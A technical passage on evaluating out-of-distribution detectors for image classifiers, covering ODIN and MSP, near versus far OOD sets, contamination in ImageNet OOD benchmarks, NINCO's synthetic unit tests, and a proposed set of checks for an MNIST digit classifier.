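On average, ODIN seems to have halved the error, but the two noise sets account for 56% of that improvement, the five sets of photographs from other collections for 43%, and the held-out classes for less than 1%. Switching from MSP to ODIN therefore brings almost no benefit when the task is to detect new kinds of object in the same kind of photograph.

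Even the two-point gain on the held-out classes is uncertain. CIFAR-100 has 100 test images per class, so the 20 classes have 2,000 in total. Liang and colleagues set aside 1,000 images from each OOD set for tuning, and a rate of about 80% measured on the other 1,000 has a standard error of 1.3 points. However, ODIN also did better than MSP on the two other networks, by 3 points on one and 4 on the other.

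Liang and colleagues tuned ODIN on examples of the held-out classes they wanted it to detect, trying temperatures up to 1,000, but no setting helped much. The best temperature was 1, which means no temperature scaling, and the best perturbation was 0.00005. With these settings ODIN is almost identical to MSP.

Their suggested explanation is that a high temperature helps when the lower logits of an OOD image bunch together while those of an ID image spread out. When they showed a network a red pepper, a held-out class, the logits looked much like those for an apple, a trained class. In both cases the second and third largest logits were close behind the top one. The pepper shares features with trained classes, so the pattern that ODIN relies on was missing.

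### Measuring how near an OOD set is

Liang and colleagues also measured how far each OOD set was from the training classes, using the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). MMD compares the average similarity of images within each dataset with the average similarity between the two datasets. Two images are less similar the more their pixel values differ. The 20 held-out classes were 0.057 from the 80 training classes, the resized photographs about 0.1, and the cropped ones about 0.4.

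These distances rank the held-out classes correctly, but they predict little else about the results for the network in the table. The cropped sets are about four times as far away as the resized ones, yet ODIN's FPR95 is only a few points lower on them. Winkens and colleagues object that pixel distance can only recognise nearly identical images. Two 7s of the same shape can be far apart by this measure if one is a few pixels to the left of the other.

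They propose the confusion log probability (CLP), which measures how often a classifier trained on both datasets confuses one with the other:

1. Combine the ID and OOD datasets and train several classifiers on all their classes together. Winkens and colleagues used five.
2. Give the classifiers OOD images that they have not seen in training.
3. For each image x, average the classifiers' probabilities for each ID class k. Call the result cₖ(x).
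4. Add these up over the ID classes, average over the n images, and take the logarithm:

CLP = log( (1/n) Σₓ Σₖ cₖ(x) )

A value near 0 means that the classifiers mistake most OOD images for trained classes even after seeing labelled examples of both. With natural logarithms, −2.3 corresponds to an average probability of 10% and −6.9 to 0.1%. The measure also works for single classes. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, oak trees scored −5.34, while leopards scored −1.93 because CIFAR-10 contains cats and dogs.

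The table lists the range of CLP over the OOD classes and the AUROC of four detectors. "Gram matrices" uses correlations between a network's internal features. "Contrastive" is Winkens and colleagues' own method.

| ID and OOD data | CLP | MSP | Mahalanobis | Gram matrices | Contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | −4.5 to −2.6 | 77.1% | 77.5% | 67.9% | 78.3% |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | −7.4 to −0.8 | 86.4% | 88.2% | 79.0% | 92.9% |
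| CIFAR-10, house numbers | −12.1 to −7.6 | 89.9% | 99.1% | 99.5% | 99.5% |

Gram matrices tied for the best result on house numbers and came last on both other pairs. The detectors ran on different networks, so small differences mean little, but this reversal is large enough to matter. The middle row also shows that a dataset can contain both near and far classes. Some CIFAR-100 classes resemble those of CIFAR-10 and others don't, and a single AUROC doesn't separate the two groups.

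CLP for a held-out digit can be estimated without training a model. Good classifiers get about 99.5% of MNIST digits right. If their probabilities are well calibrated, they assign a test image of a 9 an average probability of about 0.5% of being another digit, which gives a CLP of about log 0.005, or −5.3. By this measure, a 9 is about as near to the other digits as an oak tree is to the CIFAR-10 classes. It may still be hard to detect, because CLP assumes classifiers trained on labelled 9s, and the detector is trained without any. So although a high CLP shows that two classes are hard for any method to separate, a low CLP doesn't guarantee that a detector will succeed.

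Benchmarks mostly sort datasets into near and far without such a measure. According to *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Park, Jung and colleagues, 2026), OpenOOD groups the datasets for CIFAR by content, but those for ImageNet by how hard they are to detect. Detectors therefore do worse on near-OOD data for ImageNet by construction, and this result is not evidence that similarity to the training classes makes detection hard. Park and colleagues did find some independent support for the grouping, because the curvature of a network's loss with respect to its weights rose from ID to near-OOD to far-OOD images on both CIFAR datasets and on ImageNet.

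The labels are even less settled for MNIST. De la Jara and colleagues, following OpenOOD, list Fashion-MNIST as near-OOD along with notMNIST. Valdenegro-Toro's table is also based on OpenOOD, but it lists Fashion-MNIST as far-OOD, along with Kuzushiji-MNIST. Fashion-MNIST images share only their size and black background with MNIST digits, so they are far-OOD under the definition used here. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) equates far-OOD with covariate shift and near-OOD with semantic shift, although its far-OOD sets also consist of new classes. Two "near-OOD" averages may therefore cover different kinds of datasets, so it helps to check which ones each includes before comparing them.

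### Near and far scores with pretrained models

Pretraining has raised near-OOD scores more than most changes to the detector. Fort and colleagues took vision transformers pretrained on ImageNet-21k, which has about 21,000 classes, and fine-tuned them on CIFAR-100. With CIFAR-10 as the OOD set, their best network reached an AUROC of 96.2% using Mahalanobis distance and 92.1% using MSP, up from a previous best of about 85%. The researchers also tried the task themselves and scored about 96%, though they only had to recognise the ten CIFAR-10 classes, without memorising the hundred ID classes.

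These OOD classes were hardly new to the network, however. ImageNet-21k includes cars, dogs and ships, so only the last stage of training left them out. Similarly, a model pretrained on images from the web has almost certainly seen many 9s, so withholding the 9s of MNIST tests whether it can use that knowledge rather than whether it can notice an unfamiliar shape. Evaluators should state what the pretraining data contained, or train from scratch if they want to test how a model handles classes it has never seen.

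Vision-language models such as CLIP raise the same issue more sharply. CLIP learned from 400 million pairs of images and captions, and it can compare an image with any phrase. When Fort and colleagues gave it the names of the CIFAR-10 classes as labels for the OOD images, it scored 94.8% without seeing an example of them. A form reader could similarly use the labels "a handwritten letter" and "a crossed-out entry". Such labels are useful when the likely OOD inputs are known in advance, but they don't help with inputs that nobody thought of.

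Two recent papers give AUROC scores. *Don't Replace, Complement* (2026) adds a second signal to existing detectors, including MSP, on networks trained on ImageNet. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) uses CLIP with "negative texts", which are labels for things outside the ID classes.

| Detector | ID data | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP, three networks | ImageNet | 74–77% | 85–86% |
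| MSP with the second signal | ImageNet | 78–80% | 88–90% |
| CLIP with negative texts | ImageNet | 84.2% (NINCO) | 96.7% (Textures) |
| CLIP with negative texts | CIFAR-100 | 84.2% (CIFAR-10) | 99.97% (MNIST) |
| CLIP with negative texts | CIFAR-10 | 91.8% (CIFAR-100) | 100.00% (MNIST) |

The CLIP detector detects MNIST digits among photographs almost perfectly, but its score on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 is 12 points lower than the one Fort and colleagues achieved in 2021 with a transformer fine-tuned on the ID classes. A newer or larger model does not necessarily get a better near-OOD score.

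New signals also tend to help more on far-OOD data. De la Jara and colleagues used a score that measures whether an image's features change from layer to layer in the way typical of its predicted class. Adding it to a recent variant of Mahalanobis distance lowered the average FPR95 from 24.8% to 19.2% on far-OOD data, but only from 42.9% to 40.8% on near-OOD data. The three other detectors they tried showed the same pattern. They attribute this to networks often assigning a near-OOD image confidently to a similar class and then processing it much like a member of that class.

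### Holding out digits

Ahmed and Courville mention MNIST as an example of their design. For digits it works as follows:

1. Choose a digit and remove all its images from the training and validation data, and from any data used to fit the detector.
2. Train a classifier with nine outputs on the other digits. Repeat this with several random seeds.
3. Use the roughly 9,000 test images of the nine trained digits as ID data and the roughly 1,000 of the held-out digit as OOD data.
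4. Run the check with simple pixel statistics on this pair.
5. Do the same for each of the other digits, and report all ten results along with their average.

The random seed matters more here than on far-OOD data. Winkens and colleagues trained a network five times and, after each run, ranked each OOD image against the ID test images. With ordinary training on CIFAR-10, the standard deviation of an image's rank across runs was 21 percentage points for CIFAR-100 photographs (near-OOD) and 7 for house numbers (far-OOD). They suspect that ordinary training produces the features needed for near-OOD detection only by chance.

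A near-perfect score is possible in principle. Good classifiers trained on all ten digits misclassify fewer than 1% of images, so the pixels contain nearly all the information needed to tell a 9 from the other digits. A few 9s could pass for 4s, but any large shortfall is due to the classifier or the detector.

The results should differ from digit to digit, and the average can hide this. A held-out 9 resembles both a 4 and a 7, so a classifier may confidently choose one of them. A held-out 1 has an average brightness of only about 0.08, compared with 0.13 for all digits, so a detector could reject it for having too little ink. The fourth step is therefore necessary even though all the images come from one dataset.

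Splitting the digits into 0–4 for training and 5–9 for testing takes one round of training instead of ten and provides almost 4,900 OOD images. *M3OOD* (2025) uses the same design for video, dividing a set of 51 human actions into 25 for training and 26 for testing. The disadvantage, which Ahmed and Courville point out for any fixed split, is that the score depends on which look-alikes happen to fall on opposite sides. Here, the split separates 4 from 9 and 3 from 8. An evaluator could draw ten of the 252 possible splits at random and report the spread of scores.

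A more basic limitation of both designs is that they test a classifier nobody will use. A form reader has to recognize all ten digits, and a network trained on all ten learns features that one trained on five or nine does not. Held-out digits are a good way to compare detectors, but testing the deployed classifier requires images of something other than digits.

### Letters, other scripts and clothing

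The table lists the main candidates, roughly from near to far.

| OOD images | What they test | How the test can fail |
|---|---|---|
| EMNIST letters | New classes in similar handwriting and format | Some letters are identical to digits |
| Kuzushiji-MNIST | New classes in an unfamiliar script | Brush strokes differ in width and darkness from pen strokes |
| notMNIST | Printed letters from A to J | Solid printed shapes give the letters away, and an I can be a plain bar |
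| Fashion-MNIST | Objects that are not characters | Brightness and filled areas separate many images from digits |

EMNIST letters are the most useful of these for a form reader, since people do write letters in boxes meant for numbers. As with Omniglot, their weakness is look-alikes, since an O can have exactly the same shape as a 0, and an I the same shape as a 1. If look-alikes make up a share c of the OOD images, the best possible scores are

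AUROC = 1 − c / 2 and FPR95 = 0.95 c

The letter set has 26 equally sized classes, each combining upper and lower case. If every O and every I looked like a digit, c would be 2/26, or 7.7%, which would limit AUROC to 96.2% and keep FPR95 above 7%. The effect is much smaller in Omniglot, where look-alikes are a small part of the 1,623 characters. Other letter-digit pairs are harder to judge, such as Z and 2, S and 5, or lower-case g and 9.

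Removing O and I before the test is reasonable, but reporting each letter separately is better. A detector that accepts most Os and rejects most Ks is working as well as can be expected, but its average could be similar to that of a worse detector that accepts half of both. No image detector can distinguish an O written in a number box from a zero. Only the context can reveal the mistake, such as a postcode that does not exist.

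Some copies of EMNIST store the images with rows and columns swapped. Unless this is corrected, the letters lie on their sides, and the test measures how the classifier responds to unfamiliar orientation. Looking at a dozen images is enough to find the mistake.

Few Kuzushiji-MNIST characters look exactly like digits, which makes the correct answer clearer, but their brush strokes could also help a detector tell them from MNIST digits. The dataset's average brightness is about 0.19, compared with 0.13 for MNIST and 0.29 for Fashion-MNIST. For both Kuzushiji-MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, evaluators should measure how well brightness alone separates the images from MNIST before crediting a detector. The typeface letters of notMNIST were the hardest of the older OOD sets for MSP, so a set that looks plainly different from MNIST can still be difficult for a particular detector.

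### Trained classes hidden in the OOD set

Unlike noise, a test set of related classes risks contamination with images of trained classes. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein documented how serious this problem is for ImageNet in *In or Out?* (2023). They inspected 400 random images from each of a dozen OOD sets and counted those that contained an object from one of the 1,000 trained classes.

| OOD set for ImageNet | Images showing a trained class |
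|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| SSB-easy | 53.4% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Some of the overlap is in the class definitions, since Places has a class "hayfield" and "hay" is a trained class. In other cases the class is new but an individual image still shows a trained class, as when a picture of the sky includes a plane.

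Contamination lowers every detector's score, but it hurts good classifiers the most. In one photograph, a fruit bat hangs in front of some oranges, and "orange" is a trained class. A strong vision transformer confidently recognised the oranges, which the test counts as an error, while a weaker network was credited with a correct rejection because it predicted "squirrel monkey" with low confidence. When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the contaminated images from Species, FPR95 improved by 33.2% for Mahalanobis distance and by 25.6% for MSP, so the contamination had also made the difference between the two detectors look smaller.

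They then built a clean set called NINCO, with 5,879 images in 64 classes, and checked every image by hand. OpenOOD now uses NINCO and SSB-hard as its two near-OOD sets for ImageNet. If its copy of SSB-hard is as contaminated as the sample, then by the formula above an ideal detector could reach an AUROC of only about 79% on SSB-hard and about 90% on the average of the two sets. The near-OOD scores of 74–80% in *Don't Replace, Complement* are averages of this kind, so they may have less room for improvement than they appear to.

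Digit tests are easier to keep clean because an image of a single character has no background that could contain a trained class. Some letters may still look like digits, but a person can check one example of each letter in minutes. That check can miss mislabelled images and unusual handwriting, so it is also worth inspecting the OOD images that the detector accepts with the highest scores. If most of them are legible digits, the test can't measure much further improvement. This inspection should serve only to estimate contamination, because deleting the images it finds would inflate the score.

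### Features the classifier never learned

Li and colleagues object to any method that detects new classes from a classifier's outputs or features, because training rewards only features that tell the trained classes apart. A network trained on every digit except 9 must separate a 4 from a 7, but it doesn't have to record whether the top of a 4 is open or closed. If it ignores that detail, a 9 and a 4 have nearly the same features, and no detector that works on those features can separate them.

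To find out how often this happens, they trained a linear classifier to separate ID from OOD images using a network's features and labelled examples of both. They call it an oracle because a real detector never has such examples. Even the oracle made errors on new classes close to those of ImageNet. Its AUROC was more than 5 points below 100% even with features from the largest model they tried, which was trained on a huge collection of web images. They regard this error as irreducible for any detector that uses the same features.

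A second part of the error comes from features that are present but irrelevant. When Li and colleagues limited Mahalanobis distance to the directions that best separated a given OOD set from the ID data, AUROC rose by more than 10 points on average. But the best directions for one OOD set made detection worse on others, so choosing them requires knowing the OOD set in advance.

Winkens and colleagues start from the same observation and conclude that the training should change. In contrastive training, a network sees two altered versions of each image, for example with different cropping or colours, and learns to give them similar features while keeping the features of different images apart. To do this, it has to record details that distinguish individual images, including ones that don't help with the class labels. Contrastive training, together with a change to the training labels that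 tightened the class clusters, raised AUROC on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 from 63.9% to 78.3% on the same architecture. However, a network trained on cars and trucks still mistook pickup trucks and buses for those classes.

The results partly support both sides. Richer training adds features that help with new classes, as Li and colleagues accept for large-scale pretraining, but no training method is certain to add the feature that the next new class requires. A good score on held-out 9s therefore does not guarantee a good score on held-out 3s, let alone on letters.

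The oracle can also help diagnose a detector that does badly on a held-out digit. For a network trained without 9s, the oracle is a linear classifier fitted to the network's features for half the images of 9s and other digits, with its AUROC measured on the other half. If the oracle reaches 99% and the detector 80%, the features separate 9s from the other digits, and a better score might use that difference. If the oracle also reaches only 80%, changing the score is unlikely to help much, and the network needs different training.

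## Using simple synthetic inputs as pass-or-fail checks

A detector that handles held-out digits well may still accept a black image. Such images occur when a scanner lamp fails, something covers the lens, a file arrives incomplete or somebody leaves a box on the form empty. *ICONIC-444* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) lists sensor failures, corrupted data and poor lighting among the unexpected inputs that classifiers meet. Noise and blank images therefore belong in a test as pass-or-fail checks, but not as a way to rank detectors. Accepting either one strongly suggests a fault, while a high AUROC on noise is only weak evidence of quality because average brightness alone does equally well.

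### NINCO's 17 unit tests

Bitterwolf and colleagues published a set of such checks alongside NINCO, their collection of hand-checked photographs for ImageNet classifiers. They call them unit tests, a programmer's term for small checks on single parts of a program. Each of the 17 tests has 400 computer-generated images of one kind:

- four kinds of blank image (black, white, a random grey or a random colour);
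- four kinds of coloured stripes;
- three kinds of noise with independent pixels (uniform, Gaussian, and Rademacher noise, where every colour value is either 0 or 1);
- photographs with shuffled pixels;
- five kinds of blurred noise, including blurred versions of the shuffled photographs.

A detector fails a test if its FPR95 is above 10%, a limit that users can change. Its score is the number of tests it fails, which should be zero for a good detector. Bitterwolf and colleagues advise against averaging because an average can hide a serious fault. For example, if a detector accepts every black image but rejects everything in the other 16 tests, its average FPR95 is 100 / 17, or about 6%, which looks excellent.

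With 400 images, a rate near 10% has a standard error of 1.5 percentage points, so results of 9% and 11% are practically the same even though they fall on opposite sides of the limit. The black and white tests have no such uncertainty because the images in each test differ only in size. Once resized for the classifier, they are identical, so the detector accepts all of them or none.

The table gives FPR95 on six of the tests for ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network trained only on ImageNet-1K (1,000 classes). The cosine detector scores an image by the angle between its features and the nearest class mean. ViM (virtual-logit matching) uses the features to compute an extra logit for "OOD".

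| Detector | Black | White | Grey | One colour | Horizontal stripes | Smooth noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 60.5% | 0.8% |
| Cosine | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 27.5% | 0% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 87.5% | 27.5% |
| ViM | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.0% | 24.5% |

Mahalanobis distance and ViM accepted every blank image. MSP rejected all of them but accepted most of the striped images, so it is not a safe choice for this network either.

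Pretraining on the larger ImageNet-21k removed some of these failures. With the pretrained ConvNeXt, Mahalanobis distance rejected all the striped images and accepted only 2.8% of the images in one random colour, but it still accepted every black, white and grey image. An evaluator who skipped the black images because the detector had passed the random-colour test would have missed the failure most likely to occur in practice.

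The same pattern appeared across 26 classifiers. ViM, Mahalanobis distance and relative Mahalanobis distance each failed several tests on at least 21 of them, while the cosine detector did so on only seven. Relative Mahalanobis distance, which was designed for near-OOD data, is the Mahalanobis distance minus the image's distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the training images.

These failures are hard to predict from results on photographs. The next table shows both for three classifiers. DeiT III is a vision transformer trained only on ImageNet-1K. BiT, a convolutional network, and ViT, another vision transformer, were both pretrained on ImageNet-21k. "Relative cosine" passes the cosine similarities through a softmax, so it compares the best class with the others.

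| Classifier | Detector | Mean FPR95 on NINCO photographs | Unit tests failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT III | MSP | 67.3% | 3 |
| DeiT III | Relative Mahalanobis | 59.4% | 14 |
| DeiT III | Relative cosine | 56.9% | 1 |
| BiT | MSP | 67.8% | 11 |
| BiT | Mahalanobis | 50.0% | 0 |
| ViT | MSP | 51.9% | 0 |
| ViT | ViM | 32.6% | 2 |
| ViT | Mahalanobis | 27.5% | 0 |

On DeiT III, switching from MSP to relative Mahalanobis distance improves the result on photographs by 8 points but causes 11 more test failures. On BiT, MSP fails tests, while Mahalanobis distance passes them all. On ViT, MSP passes all 17 tests but accepts about half of the NINCO photographs. A detector's pass therefore applies only to the classifier it was tested on, and retraining that classifier means running the checks again.

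### How a blank image passes a distance check

Surprisingly, a detector based on distance from the training data can accept a black square. *Mahalanobis++*, a 2025 paper, traces the problem to the length of the feature vector.

Images with little variation in colour often produce small activations, so the feature vectors that the detector uses are short. On one transformer, *Mahalanobis++* reports a clear correlation between feature length and the OOD score. The detector scored images with short feature vectors as in-distribution, whether they were or not. Lengthening the feature vectors of OOD images improved detection, and shortening them made it worse.

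A small example shows why short vectors score well. Suppose a network has 100 independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1 within a class, and the class mean is 0.5 on every feature. A typical member of the class has a squared Mahalanobis distance of about 100 from the mean, or 1 per feature. An image whose features are all zero has a squared distance of 100 × 0.5² = 25, so it scores better than almost every real member.

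The direction of a short vector hardly matters. If an image's feature vector h is at right angles to the class mean μ, its squared distance is

|h − μ|² = |h|² + |μ|² = |h|² + 25

A threshold of about 124 accepts 95% of the class. The detector therefore accepts any such image with |h|² below 99, even though its features point in a completely different direction from the class mean. Real members have an average |h|² of 125.

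ViM probably fails for a related reason. It finds the directions in which the training features vary most, measures the length of the part of an image's feature vector that lies outside them, and turns that length into a logit for an extra "OOD" class. When the whole vector is short, that part tends to be short too, which makes the "OOD" logit low.

The cosine detector avoids the problem because an angle does not depend on length. *Mahalanobis++* similarly proposes dividing every feature vector by its length before fitting the Gaussians and measuring distances. A blank image then passes as in-distribution only if its features point in roughly the same direction as those of a trained class.

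Every MNIST digit has a black background. If black is encoded as 0, the first layer's output for an all-black image depends only on that layer's biases. Ordinary training doesn't control where the resulting features lie, so the evaluator has to run the image through the detector to see whether it is rejected.

### Far inputs can be harder than near ones

Krumpl and colleagues tested simple inputs alongside three other groups of OOD images. They photographed small objects, mostly food, as they fell through an industrial sorting machine, and collected 3.1 million images in 444 classes. They trained classifiers on four tasks, ranging from 7 almond-related classes to 324 classes of food, and ran 22 detectors on these groups:

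- near-OOD: foods outside the trained classes;
- far-OOD: objects other than food, such as glass and stones;
- extreme-OOD: pictures from ImageNet and three other public collections;
- synthetic: 25 types with 500 images each, most of them also in NINCO's unit tests. New types include food images with swapped colour channels and a random shape on the machine's blue background.

The table gives AUROC for five of the detectors, averaged over the four tasks, two network designs and three training runs. GRAM is the detector based on correlations between internal features.

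| Detector | Near | Far | Extreme | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 88.1% | 94.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| ViM | 85.5% | 93.6% | 97.1% | 96.4% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 82.3% | 87.8% | 92.2% | 89.7% |
| ODIN | 83.8% | 91.1% | 86.7% | 84.5% |
| MSP | 79.9% | 85.9% | 81.0% | 77.7% |

Synthetic images were far easier to detect than unfamiliar foods with GRAM but slightly harder with MSP. Twelve of the 22 detectors had a lower AUROC on synthetic images than on near-OOD images.

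By FPR95, however, all but one of the 22 detectors accepted a smaller share of the synthetic images than of the near-OOD ones. MSP accepted 62.4% of the synthetic images, compared with 68.8% of the near-OOD ones. The two measures can disagree because AUROC also depends on how high the accepted images score, and some synthetic images evidently scored very high. An image that outscores nearly all the food images lowers AUROC much more than one that barely clears the threshold, but FPR95 counts them equally.

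Whether synthetic images are easier to detect than near-OOD ones can also depend on the classifier. On the almond task, MSP with a small ConvNeXt trained from scratch had an AUROC of 61.1% on synthetic images and 73.1% on near-OOD ones. With a pretrained version, the order reversed, with AUROCs of 93.9% and 87.7%. But with a larger pretrained vision transformer they were 69.0% and 78.9%, so pretraining does not reliably make synthetic images easier to detect than near-OOD ones.

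GRAM's success may not carry over to other data, since it came last on both near-OOD pairs in the comparison by Winkens and colleagues. Krumpl and colleagues suggest that the uniform background and closely controlled photography in their own images produce compact clusters of features, which suit detectors like GRAM. MNIST digits also have a uniform background, so GRAM is worth trying on them.

GRAM's average FPR95 of 0.44% on synthetic images covers 600 combinations of 25 image types, four tasks, two designs and three runs. Even an average this low could include complete failures on two or three combinations if GRAM perfectly rejected the images in all the others. Counting failures for each type and classifier would reveal such cases.

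### What random sampling cannot show

Suppose that a detector rejects all 10,000 images of uniform noise. If it accepts a share p of such noise, the probability of seeing no acceptances in n independent images is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the largest p that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 / n

The bound is 0.03% for 10,000 images and 0.75% for the 400 images in a NINCO test. It applies only to images generated in the same way as those tested, so it does not cover noise with less contrast, blurred noise or the same noise added after normalisation.

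Even for noise generated that way, the bound allows a detector to accept 0.03% of the roughly 10^1888 possible images in the MNIST format, which is more than 10^1884 images. A detector could accept every handwritten letter ever scanned and still pass the noise test, because noise almost never produces an image of a letter.

An evaluator can find some noise images that receive high confidence by searching for them. In *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, Meinke and Hein (2019) started from uniform noise images and changed the pixels within a limited distance to raise the classifier's confidence as far as possible. Several methods that gave low confidence on the original noise gave high confidence on the altered images.

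Altered noise is still an unlikely input. Yoon, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers*, therefore searched among more natural images. They used classifiers and other models trained on CIFAR-10, with house numbers as the OOD set, and varied the house numbers in three ways:

- geometry: rotating, shifting, scaling and shearing an existing image;
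- colour: changing its brightness, contrast, saturation and hue;
- generation: producing new house numbers with a generative network controlled by 64 variables.

The search makes small random changes to these settings. It favours changes that produce an image the detector scores as more in-distribution, but sometimes accepts a worse image to avoid getting stuck. After 2,000 steps, it keeps the best-scoring image. The table gives AUROC on ordinary house numbers and on the images from each search. Outlier exposure trains a classifier to make low-confidence predictions on a large set of additional images, and GOOD is a detector with proven guarantees.

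| Detector | Ordinary images | Geometry | Colour | Generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSI | 99.8% | 94.0% | 99.2% | 89.3% |
| Outlier exposure | 99.7% | 75.1% | 95.3% | 62.0% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 99.3% | 74.7% | 48.4% | 16.9% |
| GOOD | 94.3% | 56.5% | 66.4% | 51.5% |

The top three detectors score within half a point of each other on the ordinary images, but they differ widely under the searches. For Mahalanobis distance, the best-scoring generated house number outranked all but two of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test photographs. Yoon and colleagues suggest that CSI resisted the geometric and colour searches because its training uses similar changes.

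An AUROC from a search measures the worst case, so it should be lower than an ordinary AUROC, and it does not estimate how often a detector will fail in use. A search that finds no failures does not prove the detector is safe, since a longer search or a different set of changes might find some. Searches are mainly useful for showing what the failures look like. For two likelihood models and an autoencoder, which scores images by how well it reconstructs them, the worst cases were blurry images with large areas of a single colour. This result supports including blank and smooth images in a fixed set of checks.

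### What proofs of low confidence cover

A proof can cover every image in a region, including those that no search has found. Meinke and Hein proved such a result for a modified classifier, even though ordinary ReLU networks become arbitrarily confident far from their training data. Their method estimates how dense the training data and a set of OOD images are around an input x, then mixes the network's answer with a uniform one:

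p(k | x) = w(x) · p_net(k | x) + (1 − w(x)) / M

where M is the number of classes and w(x) is the share of the combined density that comes from the training data, after weighting each density by how common its kind of input is assumed to be. Far from the training data, w(x) approaches zero and each of ten digits gets a probability of about 10%, whatever the network's own answer. To keep confidence below 11%, w(x) must be at most about 1.1%, since 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.011 ≈ 0.11.

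Meinke and Hein give an explicit distance beyond which confidence must be low, and a bound on confidence for all images within a ball around a chosen input. In their search experiment, the bound for balls around noise was 1.1 divided by the number of classes, or 11% with ten classes.

Neither result guarantees that the classifier will reject a letter or a blank image. Letters can lie close to digits, where w(x) is near 1 and the network's own confidence applies. In ordinary pixel distance, a black image is about 9 from a typical MNIST digit, slightly less than the distance of roughly 10 between two randomly chosen digits.

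GOOD, the method in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020), provides guarantees closer to the data. It lets every pixel of an OOD image vary within a small range and calculates the range of values each layer can produce. This gives an upper limit on confidence for all the altered images at once, and training lowers this limit on a large set of OOD images. The resulting digit classifier separated EMNIST letters from MNIST digits better than earlier methods, although its training included no letters.

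Each of these guarantees covers only small changes to one image's pixels. Rotating a letter by a few degrees can change many pixels by much more than the permitted amount, so the proof does not apply to rotated images. Yoon and colleagues' geometric search could therefore reduce GOOD's AUROC from 94.3% to 56.5% without contradicting the proof.

Training against noise also has a limited effect on letters. Hein and colleagues tested two methods that penalise confidence on noise during training. Both lowered confidence to about 10% for most predictions on worst-case noise images the size of MNIST digits. Confidence on EMNIST letters fell much less, which they attributed to letters resembling digits.

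### A set of checks for a digit classifier

NINCO's tests need some adapting for MNIST, since the images are small and have no colour. An evaluator should set the detector's threshold on genuine digits, leave it unchanged for all the checks, and report each failure by name. The following set takes little time to run:

1. **Blank images.** Test all 256 uniform greys, from black to white. These are all the blank images that the format allows, so the result has no sampling error. A form reader should reject every one, and scans of real empty boxes are a useful addition.
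2. **Noise.** Generate at least 400 images each of uniform noise, random black and white pixels, and clipped Gaussian noise with several standard deviations between 0.05 and 1. Add digits with shuffled pixels. NINCO's 10% limit is a reasonable maximum, but a detector that accepts even 5% of noise deserves investigation.
3. **Smooth and striped images.** Blur uniform noise and stretch the result to the full range from black to white. NINCO blurs by 10 to 85 pixels on photographs typically about 500 pixels wide, which corresponds to about 0.5 to 5 pixels on a 28-pixel image. Add horizontal stripes of random greys, but leave out single vertical bars because they look like a 1.
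4. **Damaged scans.** Keep the top seven rows of each test digit, which usually contain only about three rows of ink, and fill the rest with black, grey or white to imitate an incomplete file. Remove any image that a person can still read, since rejecting a legible digit would be an error.
5. **A search for worst cases.** Start from a few hundred noise images and letters that the detector rejects. Change the noise pixel by pixel, and change the letters by small rotations, shifts and differences in size or line width, keeping whatever raises the detector's score. Look at every accepted image before counting it as a failure, because a slightly altered letter can become a legible digit. Report the share of successful searches separately, along with the permitted changes and the number of steps.

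## Tuning detectors and reporting results across test sets

Most detectors have settings to choose before a test, such as a threshold, a network layer or a temperature. The usual method is to try several values on some OOD images and keep the best one. If those images are noise, many values may work perfectly, so the choice between them is arbitrary.

Suppose that digits score above 0.95, noise below 0.60, and handwritten letters between 0.80 and 0.90. Any threshold from 0.60 to 0.95 separates digits from noise. An evaluator who picks the midpoint, about 0.78, will accept every letter, although a threshold of 0.93 would have rejected them all. AUROC is 100% for both noise and letters, so it does not reveal this problem. Setting the threshold from digits alone, for example at the score that 95% of them reach, avoids it. A temperature or a layer is harder to choose from digits alone, because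 the choice matters only for how well the detector separates digits from other inputs.

### What ODIN's tuning tables leave out

In their main experiments, Liang and colleagues tuned ODIN separately for each OOD set. Using 1,000 images from the set, they tried ten temperatures from 1 to 1,000 and 21 perturbation sizes from 0 to 0.004, and kept the pair with the lowest FPR95. They then tested ODIN on the set's remaining images. MSP has no parameters to tune, so it did not benefit from this access to the OOD set.

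To find out how much this mattered, they also tuned ODIN on one set and tested it on the others. The table gives FPR95 for a wide residual network (WRN-28-10) trained on CIFAR-10. Gaussian and uniform noise led to the same results, so they share a column.

| Test set | MSP | ODIN tuned on the test set's source | ODIN tuned on noise | ODIN tuned on cropped LSUN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet, cropped | 38.9% | 23.4% | 26.5% | 27.1% |
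| TinyImageNet, resized | 45.6% | 25.5% | 27.9% | 32.9% |
| LSUN, cropped | 35.0% | 21.8% | 29.7% | 21.8% |
| LSUN, resized | 35.0% | 17.6% | 19.1% | 25.6% |
| iSUN | 40.6% | 21.3% | 22.8% | 28.9% |

Tuning on noise worsened ODIN's results by 1.5 to 7.9 points, but ODIN still beat MSP on every test set. For the other four sets, noise was a better tuning set than the cropped LSUN photographs. On a second network, a DenseNet, tuning on noise worsened results only on cropped LSUN, where FPR95 rose from 8.1% to 13.8%. Liang and colleagues concluded that the choice of tuning set appears to be unimportant.

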